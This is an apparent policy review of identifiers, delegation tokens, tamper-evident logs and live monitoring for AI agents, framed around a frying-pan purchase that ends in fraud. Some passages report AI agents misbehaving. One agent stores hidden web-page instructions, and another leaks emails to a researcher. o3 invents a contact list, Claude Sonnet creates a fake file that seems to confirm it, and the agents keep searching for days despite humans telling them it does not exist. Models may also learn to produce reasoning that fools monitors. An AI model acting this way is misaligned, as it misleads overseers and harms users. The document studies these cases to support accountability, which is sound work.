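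The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which a user's agent starts sub-agents at several deployers to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links between the IDs back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might also find them by tracing IP addresses, so in this case the IDs would mainly save time.

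Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish two things an ID can contain. Identity binding connects the agent to a legally recognised person or company. Certification adds claims about the agent, for example that it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Binding does not require a public name, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed for legal action.

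### Signing a request

Anyone can type another company's name into a request. *IDs for AI Systems* lists three ways to cheat: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures are the usual defence. For the purchasing agent, they could work like this:

1. The deployer's software generates two linked numbers, called keys. The deployer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
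2. When the agent places an order, the software uses the private key and the text of the order to calculate a signature, which it sends along with the order.
3. The marketplace uses the public key to check that the signature fits this exact text. It never needs the private key.

The signature has to cover the agent's ID and the order together. Otherwise, someone could copy a genuine ID from one message into another. If someone changes an order for 40 pans to 400 in transit, the signature check fails. A thief could still copy the whole message and send it again, so the signed text should also include the time and a number that the deployer never reuses.

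Web Bot Auth applies this method to agents that visit ordinary websites. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls it promising in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online. In October 2025 it was still a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Browserbase, which provides infrastructure for agents, was working on it with the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel. A valid signature would identify the platform that sent a request, but it would not show that the kitchenware shop had authorised a purchase.

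### Proving that the user agreed

People already delegate to software through OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let an app read someone's calendar. The app receives a token with limited permissions, so it never needs the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for agents and the gaps in them, points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to agree and that permission passes to only one program. Developers who use OAuth unchanged may let the agent reuse the user's token, and the service's records then look as if the user had taken the agent's actions.

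South therefore recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, worked out a more detailed scheme using three tokens. For the shop it would involve these steps:

1. The owner signs in with an identity provider, much as people use a Google account to sign in to other websites. The provider issues a token that identifies the owner.
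2. The owner registers the agent, or the deployer does this automatically. A second token identifies the agent and may include details such as its limitations.
3. The owner signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the owner has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens. The service checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and compares the request with the permission.

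The hard part is writing the permission in a form that software can enforce. Ordinary software can enforce a limit of $500 per seller, but not an instruction such as "Keep the best-selling items available at the lowest price." South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the owner's wishes into enforceable rules, which the owner would then review. They want the rules to restrict access to resources, such as accounts and files, because these restrictions still hold if someone tricks the agent. A rule can also require the owner's approval for unusual actions, although people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

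The owner may also want to cancel the permission early. If the bank checks with the identity provider before every payment, cancellation can take effect at once, but each payment takes longer and depends on the provider being available. If the bank checks only the token, a cancelled permission may keep working until the token expires. Short expiry times help less with agents than with people, because agents can act so quickly. South describes an agent that makes hundreds of changes to an advertising budget within seconds, and suggests also limiting the number of operations. If a token is valid for only one payment, a thief can make only one payment with it.

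### The frying pan order with credentials

Suppose the owner's delegation token allows the agent to spend up to $5,000 a month on kitchenware. That weekend, the agent gives its sub-agent a narrower token, valid for 24 hours, that allows it to spend up to $2,500 on frying pans. The sub-agent finds the fraudulent seller and pays $2,400.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) would add evidence about this purchase. As South explains, the owner's general instruction becomes a signed Intent Mandate, and a Cart Mandate records approval of the exact order. Normally the user approves the order, but for tasks authorised in advance the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions. The agent does so here because nobody at the shop is watching. The Cart Mandate proves that the order fell within the owner's instructions, even though the owner never saw the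 order.

What each party learns depends on who may see which part of the credentials. A plausible arrangement would be:

| Party | What it learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | An agent from a known deployer has permission to spend this amount for a verified customer | The customer's name, if the deployer withholds it |
| Bank | The shop's owner authorised the agent, the agent passed on part of this authority, and the payment is within both limits | Whether the seller has any pans |
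| Investigator | The whole chain from the owner to the sub-agent, the agent card and the deployer's contact details | Why the sub-agent chose this seller, and who the seller is |

These credentials help the investigator. Without them, the payment might look exactly like one the owner made personally, and the investigator would first have to establish that an agent was involved.

The fraud still succeeds, because every check gives the correct answer. The shop would still need a pause before the first payment to a new seller, which the bank's software could enforce using the shop's payment history. The credentials also identify the buyer's side, but the danger came from the seller. South and colleagues want agents to verify each other before they cooperate. If the marketplace had applied the same standard to its sellers, the fraudster might have had to give a real name or find another marketplace.

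The customers' addresses are harder to protect, because a limit on payments doesn't restrict what an agent sends in a message. South recommends additional software that can, for example, hide personal data before it reaches the model. But the software would have to let real suppliers see the addresses and withhold them from a fraudulent one.

### Agents that carry no identifier

An agent can avoid identification by presenting no ID. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's. An unsigned request to a website may come from a person, an agent or an ordinary program.

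Services could refuse requests without an ID. Chan and colleagues expect this to work best where a service deals only with agents. Elsewhere, it would also affect traditional software, which has no such IDs, and tests for telling humans from machines are unreliable. They recommend a milder policy in *IDs for AI Systems*, under which agents without IDs could still use services but might face limits on how many requests they can make. This would give honest users a reason to identify their agents, but would matter less to a fraudster who needs only one payment to go through.

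Agents that people run on their own hardware are a related problem, because there is no deployer to attach the ID. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought that deployers probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them. They also counted companies that provide only the underlying model as deployers. But if the scaffolding runs on the user's computer, the model company handles only the model's input and output text. The user's computer sends the order to the marketplace, and the user can remove any identifier first.

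Both 2024 papers cite Let's Encrypt as a model. It is a non-profit organisation that issues free certificates to websites automatically. A similar service could let people add IDs to their own agents, so that they would not have to go through a large deployer to access services that require IDs. However, an automatic website certificate shows only that the applicant controls the web address. An equivalent for agents might show that two requests came from the holder of the same key without revealing who that was. Tracing an agent to a person would also require someone to verify the user's identity.

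Chan and colleagues also suggest that compute providers could ask customers with large deployments to prove that they use identifiers or similar measures. This would miss someone running one agent at home. Instead of blocking such people, the law could consider whether they used identifiers when deciding their liability. This would give a business that expects to be sued a reason to use identifiers, but it would not influence someone who expects never to be found.

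### Stolen and borrowed credentials

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key, but that person may have stolen it. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. FAPI, a set of security rules for banking and other high-risk services, requires tokens that work only for the software that received them. *AI Identity* describes another defence, in which a digital vault keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it, so a thief who copies the reference gets nothing usable.

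Neither defence helps if an attacker persuades the agent to misbehave. When Ash, one of the OpenClaw agents, gave other people's emails to a researcher, nobody had stolen its credentials, so a perfect identifier would have confirmed that the real Ash sent them.

People can also lend an ID on purpose, or use their own to buy something for someone who would not qualify. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors and see no easy way to prevent it. They also warn that an attacker's agent could pose as another user's, leaving that innocent user to prove that the ID system was wrong, so they argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

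### Sub-agents that inherit authority

When one agent delegates to another, the service at the end of the chain needs to verify every link back to the user. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require this. Each agent could pass on no more authority than it had.

This rule limits each sub-agent's spending but not their total. The purchasing agent, with its limit of $5,000, could start ten sub-agents and give each a token for $2,500. Each token would be narrower than the agent's own, but together they would authorise $25,000. To enforce the owner's budget, the bank would have to add up payments by the agent and all its sub-agents.

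An agent can create the narrower tokens in two main ways. It can request each one from a central server, which makes permissions easier to cancel but causes delays. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons that lets a token's holder add restrictions and pass it on without contacting anyone. This is faster, but South finds no clear way to cancel all the copies at once if the owner withdraws permission from the first agent.

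These problems are easier to solve within one company, because it controls all the systems involved. Across companies, *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service along a chain trace the authority back to the original person. Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote that same month that systems rarely use cryptography to verify the links between agents. For now, the shop's bank could probably confirm that the deployer's software had sent the payment request, but a sub-agent run by a different company might break the chain.

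Links between the IDs of parent and child agents can also fail without forgery. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues note that a user could manually copy the contents of one session into a new one. The new instance would then continue the old one's work under an unrelated ID. Deployers could look for similar sessions, but they would have to inspect what their customers write.

### Agents that change

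An identifier is most useful if the thing it names stays the same. But an agent can change its memory during a task, and its developers can replace the model without changing the agent's name. Chan and colleagues propose a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes, including after fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's data. A session that the user reopens would keep its identifier, because its history still helps to explain its behaviour.

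These rules are sensible, but they rely on someone updating the records. According to the same paper, as of April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system's tests and risks. A genuine ID linked to that document could still have given outdated information.

Changes to an agent's memory are harder to handle than a new model. Suppose an auditor certifies the purchasing agent on Monday, and on Wednesday it reads a web page with hidden instructions to prefer a certain seller. If the agent stores those instructions, it may behave differently on Friday under the same ID and with the same model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer it runs, and leave open when someone should revoke the certificate. Issuing a new ID after every change in memory could leave an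 investigator with thousands of IDs for one agent. It would probably be better to keep one ID and record when the model, permissions and stored instructions changed.

### A valid identity behind a harmful act

A verified ID can make people trust an agent more than they should. Chan and colleagues describe a precedent from the web, where TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest companies may have been keener to get the certificate because they had more to gain from looking honest.

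The same could happen with agents. If a marketplace gave identified agents higher spending limits and fewer checks, fraudsters would have a reason to register their agents. An ID could also help fraudsters choose victims, since a seller who can see that the buyer is an agent, and which model it uses, can try tricks known to work on that model.

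## What should logs and live monitoring record?

With an identifier, the marketplace could find out which agent ordered the frying pans, but not what the agent did before or after. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes two further measures. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can stop it. An activity log records selected inputs, outputs and actions, so that people can later find out what happened.

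A deployer can monitor an agent live without keeping logs, and vice versa. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message instantly without storing the conversation. This matters to companies that do not want a supplier to store their confidential data. By 2024, some cloud companies offered certain customers language models without logging, as long as the provider could still monitor for abuse. Google's version, however, kept logs for 72 hours.

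### What live monitoring can stop

Software has to do most of the monitoring, because agents act too fast and too often for people to watch. It must also decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules. Chan and colleagues suggest checking for banned activities, forbidden tools, leaks of sensitive information and excessive use. The deployer of the purchasing agent could have stopped the leak by holding back any file of customer addresses until the owner had approved the recipient.

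A monitor can also flag actions that are harmless in themselves but would make a failure worse, such as making a very large payment or starting many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

Checking some rules requires information about several agents, such as when an agent shares a budget with its sub-agents. A monitor might also flag correlated price changes as a sign of collusion, though prices can move together because every seller's costs have risen. Monitoring doesn't require a full log, but it often requires some memory, such as at least a running total to enforce a spending cap.

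False alarms are a serious problem at scale. Suppose a deployer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of those. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless tasks, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and using automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions, so that reviewers don't approve actions unread. If the reviewers still cannot keep up, the system should slow down or pause less important agents.

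### Monitors that learn from failed runs

Rules cover only the breaches that somebody foresaw. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, trained monitors to recognise runs that were about to fail, using records of agents working on four sets of test tasks, including web browsing and customer service. After each step, a monitor used only the run so far to estimate the risk of failure within a fixed number of steps. The trained monitors did much better than random scoring, and better than a language model that scored the runs without special training.

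One version of the monitor sorted unfinished runs into a small number of states that a person can inspect. These are some of the states from the web-browsing tasks:

| What the agent was doing | Risk score | Unfinished runs in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the homepage early in the task | 0.857 | 544 |
| Clicking repeatedly without typing | 0.518 | 595 |
| Searching for the wrong thing | 0.510 | 643 |
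| Entering login details | 0.099 | 139 |
| Making a search specific to the task | 0.038 | 90 |

On average, agents returned to the homepage or made the wrong search about a quarter of the way through a run, which would leave time to intervene. The customer-service results were less clear-cut, because the riskiest state Hu and colleagues reported, in which an agent kept looking up details mid-conversation, scored only 0.357.

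These monitors predict task failure, which is different from harm. The sub-agent that bought the frying pans found a seller, stayed within its budget and completed the order, so its run would have looked successful until the pans failed to arrive. Monitors can also flag agents that are behaving correctly. One warning state in the customer-service tests covered agents that refused or passed on special requests, such as adding insurance after a booking. Some of them may have been following company policy, so a deployer that stopped every such run could be stopping agents that were doing their job properly.

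### What only becomes visible later

Logs are most useful for harms that nobody could have recognised at the time. The table applies both measures to examples from earlier sections.

| Harm | What live monitoring could do | What people could learn from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents together exceed a budget | Block the payment that breaks the limit | Which sub-agents spent the money |
| An agent pays a fraudulent seller within its budget | Pause the first payment to any new seller | How the agent found the seller |
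| An agent pays 1 per cent too much on every order | Very little, because each price looks normal | The pattern across thousands of orders |
| A hiring agent selects fewer people from one group | Very little at a single employer | The gap, if someone combines many employers' results |
| A benefits agency can no longer work without agents | Nothing, because the agents work normally | How few claims the staff still decide |

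In the last case, logs would not replace regular practice without the agents, because logs show only how many claims people decide, not how many they could decide.

Harms that develop slowly may outlast the agent that caused them. If a user replaced an agent with another that had the same instructions and memory, the harm would seem to have begun with the replacement unless someone connected the two logs. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest recording how long an agent has run and whether it uses external memory, and keeping logs well beyond the agent's lifetime.

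The deployer's log is better for reconstructing how an agent behaved. A tool provider's log covers only one service, but it includes all of that service's customers. For instance, the deployer's log might show that the sub-agent compared 12 sellers, and the marketplace's log might show that the chosen seller had taken money from 30 other buyers that week and delivered nothing. An investigator would want both logs, with a shared order number to connect them.

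### Records that can serve as evidence

Reid and colleagues separate the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of who authorised it. People may be unable to identify the agent because the record has gaps, or because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record. Better records help in both cases, but not when many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm and no step was decisive. Finding the person who authorised an action becomes difficult when several people share one account or when the log omits which user each task was for.

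A useful log needs an entry for each action that states which agent acted, what it received and did, which agent started that agent, and what permission it relied on. Each copy of an agent needs its own identifier, or the actions of ten identical sub-agents will look like the actions of one.

Logs should also record changes to shared files. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents with their own computers work on common projects. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested a genuine export. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The file spread the error without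 any message between agents, so a log of messages alone would have missed this step. An entry naming the file's creator and source would have exposed the mistake quickly.

People make some of the most important decisions before a run begins. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes recording these decisions in the same log as technical changes. The entries would include approvals, temporary exemptions from normal controls, and formal statements on matters such as testing. Each would name the responsible person and give the reasons and scope. In the purchasing agent's case, an entry might show that a manager at the deployer had switched off a pause for new sellers two weeks before the fraud. However, the paper's standard fields do not include one for a parent agent, so designers would need to add one to use the log for agents.

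### A log of the frying pan order

This sample log assumes the shop uses the delegation tokens described in the previous section. A is the purchasing agent and B is the sub-agent that A started. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Time | Agent | Action | Authority | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | A | Finds that the usual supplier has no frying pans | Owner's token: $5,000 a month for kitchenware | start | 4f1a |
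| 2 | 09:03 | A | Starts B to find a replacement | Owner's token | 4f1a | b27c |
| 3 | 09:05 | B (parent: A) | Compares 12 sellers and chooses number 881 | Token from A: $2,500 for frying pans within 24 hours | b27c | 09de |
| 4 | 09:06 | B (parent: A) | Orders 40 pans for $2,400 | Token from A | 09de | 77b0 |
| 5 | 09:07 | B (parent: A) | Pays the seller $2,400 | Token from A | 77b0 | e35d |
| 6 | 09:15 | B (parent: A) | Sends the seller the details of 40 customers | Shop's setting: agents may read the order file | e35d | c864 |
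| 7 | 09:16 | B (parent: A) | Reports to A that the order is complete | None needed | c864 | 1b93 |

An investigator could follow the payment from B to A and then to the owner. The problem in entry 6 is different, because B had permission to read the order file but nobody had decided who else could receive it.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. In the audit-trail paper's design, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone at the deployer deletes entry 6 to hide the leak. An auditor's software would find the gap as follows:

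1. It recalculates the hash of entry 5 and gets e35d.
2. It moves on to the next remaining entry, which is entry 7, and reads its previous hash, c864.
3. The two codes should be the same but are not, so it reports a break between these entries.

Changing the previous hash in entry 7 would not repair the chain, because entry 7's own hash would no longer match its content. But the chain alone cannot protect a log from someone who controls all of it and can recalculate every code. According to the paper, an auditor can also confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this requires a reference point outside the log, since a chain that ends early is still consistent. The digital signatures and external timestamping service suggested in the paper are therefore needed. If an outside service had stored the code 1b93 that morning, the deployer could not later present a different version without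 being caught.

An intact chain does not prove that the entries were true or that the deployer recorded everything. The payment service's log offers an independent check, because any payment that appears only there is one the deployer did not record.

Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary and do not fit together by default. The audit-trail paper proposes a signed pointer, which refers to an entry in another organisation's log and includes a few harmless details, such as the model's version and the hash of a file. If a different company ran B, its pointer would let an investigator verify the link to A without reading confidential data. The investigator could learn what B had done only if that company had kept the entry and was willing to show it.

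The paper includes a small software library that records events and approvals and checks the chain. The paper claims the extra work for computers and developers is modest, but it reports no measurements and no trial with auditors.

### From sequence to cause

Even a perfect log only puts events in order. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) also connects them in a graph. The system builds on W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from. It links each use of a tool to the prompt and response that informed it, and to its input and output data. An investigator can trace a bad result back to its inputs or find everything an error affected.

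Souza and colleagues designed the system with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. A physics model tests possible settings for each layer, and a GPT-4o agent chooses between the results. Each choice informs the next, so a single error could spread through thousands of layers. They demonstrated five kinds of query, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision. They ran these queries on a simulated printing workflow because the live sensor connection was not finished. They did not report how much the recording slowed the system down, or how often a query found the true source of an error.

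A link in such a graph shows that B read a web page before it chose a seller, but not that the page changed B's choice. Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of a party as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm without that party's relevant decision)

They acknowledge that nobody can observe this directly, but investigators could estimate it by repeating the run under different conditions. Suppose investigators repeat the purchase 100 times in a test environment and B pays a fraudulent seller 60 times. When they add a pause for new sellers, B does so only 15 times in 100. The estimated contribution of the deployer's decision to omit the pause is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. This test requires the log to include the model's version, the prompt, the settings and whatever each tool returned.

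The result would still not settle who deserves blame. Hu and colleagues count a party as responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. But they apply their theory less carefully to the web-browsing tests, where they attribute the wrong searches to the developer of a skill, an add-on that gives an agent extra abilities, for failing to specify the limits of a search. The monitor had detected only that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The user's instructions or the model might equally have been at fault, and nobody could tell without examining them.

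### How much to store

Suppose a typical task produces 40 events and each entry takes up 2 kB, or about 300 words. A deployer whose agents complete a million tasks a day would then need

40 × 2 kB × 1,000,000 = 80 GB a day

and 14.4 TB for 180 days. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, storing this would cost $360 a month, which is trivial for a company of that size. The estimate is sensitive to the level of detail. If each entry included full web pages and messages and took up 50 kB, the deployer would need 2 TB a day and 360 TB for 180 days.

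Reading the log is much harder than storing it. The deployer would collect 40 million entries a day. Someone who spent five seconds on each could read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take almost 7,000 people. The audit-trail paper calls for tools that summarise logs and search them for anomalies. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers a completed run and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct it. This is a good test because a deployer can have a complete log that nobody can use.

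Chan and colleagues would accept logs that summarize or sample ordinary activity, but would require full detail where the risk is high. Another option is to store a message's hash in the main log and keep the message itself under stricter access. The hash can later prove that the message has not been altered, but it cannot be used to recover a deleted message.

Keeping logs for 180 days is enough to investigate the frying pan order, which came to light after three weeks, but not the small hiring gap, which a single employer would need about 28 years to detect. For slow harms, a deployer could delete the detailed entries and keep 100 bytes about each task, such as its date, type and outcome. Ten years of these summaries would take up only 365 GB. But somebody has to decide in advance what the summaries will contain, because nobody can recover a detail the deployer did not keep.

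### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. B might have written, "Seller 881 has good reviews and the lowest price." An investigator could easily mistake this for the reason behind the purchase. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows. Souza and colleagues are less cautious, since one of their queries retrieves the model's response to find "the reasoning behind the decision".

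The text is still worth keeping. Reid and colleagues explain that the model uses it as a kind of scratch pad, and that models can solve some tasks only if they write certain steps there. They consider it one of the best available sources for understanding an agent's decision and noticing signs of misalignment.

Written reasoning therefore belongs in the log, but in a separate field labeled as model output, not as an explanation of the model's actions. An investigator can compare it with the other entries. If B wrote that the seller had good reviews but never opened the reviews, the statement had no basis. A stronger test is to change the text and run the task again. In a similar test, Fish and colleagues replaced their pricing agents' notes and found that prices changed. This is much better evidence of the notes' influence than the notes alone.

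If developers reward a model for reasoning that a monitor scores well, the model may learn to produce acceptable reasoning without behaving any better, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training. They also warn that training for better performance could gradually make the reasoning harder for people to read, so deployers should not rely on it as the only explanation they keep.

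### Agents without a deployer

If the shop's owner had downloaded a model and run the agent independently, no deployer would have kept a log. For large operations of this kind, Chan and colleagues suggest getting information from compute providers. Businesses usually rent computing power because it is cheaper than owning the machines, and a provider can notice a customer who runs a vast number of agents by how much computing power they use.

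A compute provider would know who rented its machines, for how long, and how much computing they did. These records would not show whether the customer was running agents, since training a model or rendering a film also takes a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues leave open how a provider could tell the difference. If providers inspected what their customers' programs do, much of society would be under surveillance, because a handful of companies dominate the market. As with identifiers, a more modest arrangement would be for providers to ask large customers to show that they log their own agents' actions.

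This would not cover a business as small as the kitchenware shop, so an investigator would have to start with the marketplace and the payment service, which would have records of the order and the payment (entries 4 and 5). If the seller's question and the customer file had also passed through the marketplace, it might have a record of the leak too. Neither company would know that A had started B or how B had compared the sellers. Only the owner could have recorded that, and in a dispute the other side might suspect the owner of changing the log. Sending the log's latest hash to an outside service every day would cost almost nothing and make that suspicion much easier to answer.

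## What do identifiers and logs cost in privacy and power?

The log that would help an investigator reconstruct the frying pan order also shows the shop's budget, suppliers and 40 customers' home addresses. An agent that shops for a household would leave a more intimate record, perhaps of medicines, religious books and trips to a clinic. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents replace people in enough activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

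They also think agents may be easier to monitor than people. Someone who shops, banks and writes letters without an agent leaves traces with many separate companies. If one agent does all of this, its deployer can see all of it, and a government that wants the information needs to pressure only one company.

An identifier can expose its user even if it contains no name. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that services could record which IDs they have dealt with, much as cookies track people across websites. An agent that ran for months under one ID would reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and advertisers could try to influence what it bought. Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if the records leaked, attackers could plant hidden instructions on websites the agent often visits. A deployer could reduce these risks by giving its agent a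 different ID for each service and keeping the list that connects them. But a marketplace and a payment service would then need the deployer's help to learn that they had dealt with the same agent.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that measures for tracing errors can themselves become surveillance, which they call a paradox of traceability. For example, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Similarly, someone has to monitor a security agent that watches the devices in a home, and other people with access to its data could use it for their own purposes. The paper reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia with 30 experts from universities, companies and governments. The workshop collected expert opinion and did not measure how often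 these problems occur.

### What privacy costs an investigator

Most of the proposed safeguards make some investigations harder:

| Safeguard | How it protects people | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail | The log only summarises ordinary activity | The step that later turns out to matter |
| Fewer records | Investigators must request particular records and justify each request | Patterns they did not know to look for |
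| Shorter retention | The deployer deletes routine records early | Evidence of harm that appears late |
| Aggregated access | Investigators see only totals | Individual cases |
| Selective disclosure | Each party sees only the attributes it needs | Clues in the hidden attributes |
| Data trust | Users or their representatives decide who may use the data | Time, and evidence that users refuse to release |

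Selective disclosure can hide the cause of an error. Suppose a medical agent recommends a drug that the patient is allergic to, and the allergy is recorded only in a psychiatrist's notes. An auditor who can see the prescriptions but not the notes may conclude that the agent had no access to that information.

Totals can still reveal a pattern. In the hiring example, 200 employers pooled their results and found that the agent had selected 240 fewer people from one group. Differential privacy, one of the methods Chan and colleagues suggest, adds random noise to such figures so that nobody can tell whether they include a particular person. Suppose the noise typically changes each employer's count for each group by about 3 people. It would hide the difference at a single employer, which is only about one person, but would partly cancel out in the pooled results. The pooled gap would be about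 3.2 standard errors instead of about 5.4, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. But with only totals, investigators could not read a rejected application or check whether the same people had applied to many employers.

Deletion can also protect a system from scrutiny. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British court case about police face recognition. Deleting the images of people the system did not recognise protected their privacy, but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

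A data trust may not represent everyone whose data it holds. If the purchasing agent's users ran the trust, the kitchenware shop would help decide who could see the log, but the 40 customers whose addresses are in it would not.

Limits on access usually hinder an investigator less than limits on collection, because the evidence still exists. An investigator could start with totals and request identifiable records only after finding a suspicious pattern. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring a compelling need, approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. However, a hacker can steal any record the deployer keeps, and a government can demand it. For routine, low-risk tasks, it is probably better not to collect the details and to accept that some small harms will remain unexplained.

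### Who decides which agents may act

Identifiers also give power to whoever decides which ones to accept. *Proof-of-Agentness*, a 2026 paper on verifying agents, describes two schemes already run by Cloudflare, which many websites use to manage their traffic. Verified bots recognises registered bots and agents, and Signed agents supports agents with cryptographic credentials. If enough websites relied on these schemes, an agent that Cloudflare did not recognise could lose access to much of the web.

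Platforms may have commercial reasons to keep agents out. A marketplace that earns money from advertising gains little from an agent that ignores the adverts and compares prices elsewhere. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people can switch platforms more easily if the law treats the agent as the user, but platforms can refuse the agent on the grounds of protecting platform integrity if the law treats it as automation.

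A platform could also slow an agent down or hide results from it without telling anyone, and the user might conclude that the agent itself worked poorly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and requiring platforms to disclose which access they permit, what they block and why. This seems fair, but disclosure is much less useful to a user who can't switch to another platform.

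Small developers could lose users if useful services accept only agents from certified deployers. People may have to use those deployers' agents even when they are unsuitable. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. The certified deployers might also keep excessive logs, so a rule meant to make agents accountable could reduce their users' privacy.

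In response to these concerns, the paper mainly proposes starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only where the risk is high, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Governments could also exempt personal uses and small businesses, and free certificates on the model of Let's Encrypt would help small developers. These measures would reduce the power of large deployers, but voluntary standards may not reveal malicious use, as the paper acknowledges, and an exemption for small businesses would probably cover the kitchenware shop.

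Services might also use identifiers to rank users. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues worry that services will want more information about users if it helps predict fraud, and will then unfairly turn some users away. They compare this to toxic-language detection software, which can be biased against African American English.

### Anonymity and the state

Some people have good reasons to hide their names. An employee might use an agent to send evidence of wrongdoing to a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas, and that publishing people's personal details can put them in danger. They conclude that linking agents to legal identities may not be appropriate for every use.

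One compromise is to hide the name of whoever is behind an agent from the other party but not from investigators. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes mandatory registration for agents that take economically significant actions. A seller would see a valid credential, and investigators could find out who was behind the agent if necessary. Possible penalties include excluding unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system. People who shop without an agent would face no new checks.

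Some people cannot easily do without an agent. South and colleagues want agents that act for verified people to be allowed into online spaces meant for humans, partly because some users cannot take part directly. A user who needed both an agent and anonymity could be shut out of such a space. A personhood credential, which can prove that someone is a real person without revealing who they are, would solve much of this problem.

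*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for China that relies on the government's own verification of legal identity. The user's identity stays hidden until someone lawfully uses the power to reveal it. The paper contrasts this with commercial identity systems, in which no agent is anonymous and the platform vouches for the user. The Chinese design could protect people well from strangers and companies, but it offers little to someone who mainly fears the state. A government could also force deployers in private systems to name their users. Privacy therefore depends at least as much on the rules about who can reveal a name, and who can refuse, as on the cryptography.

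A reasonable starting point is to require no more identification from an agent than from a person doing the same thing. An agent would then need none to read a news page, but would need proof of identity to make a bank transfer. The main objection is that software can repeat an act thousands of times, but a service can often deal with this by limiting requests.

### Records that serve their keeper

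Even if the right people can use a log, it may mostly benefit the organisation that keeps it. In 1993, Philip Agre used the word "capture" for reorganising work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues build on his work, arguing that keeping records for accountability has similar effects because people change what they do once they know what the record contains. One of their examples is "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office scan their badges and soon leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

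To find out what happens in practice, they surveyed 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and relied on their own accounts of their experience. Respondents could give several reasons why their organisations kept records:

- 74 per cent chose monitoring or improving the system's performance.
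- 65 per cent chose checking that it worked correctly or finding faults.
- 47 per cent chose monitoring or improving the performance of staff.
- 31 per cent chose legal and regulatory compliance.

Only 11 per cent said that anyone outside the organisation had queried or challenged the records.

Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and one reported that employees took documentation more seriously. But 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

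These percentages are evidence that such problems occur, but they are not reliable estimates of how common the problems are across companies. Most participants had no more than five years of experience, and each described an organisation from a single point of view. The survey also covered many kinds of algorithmic systems, not agents in particular.

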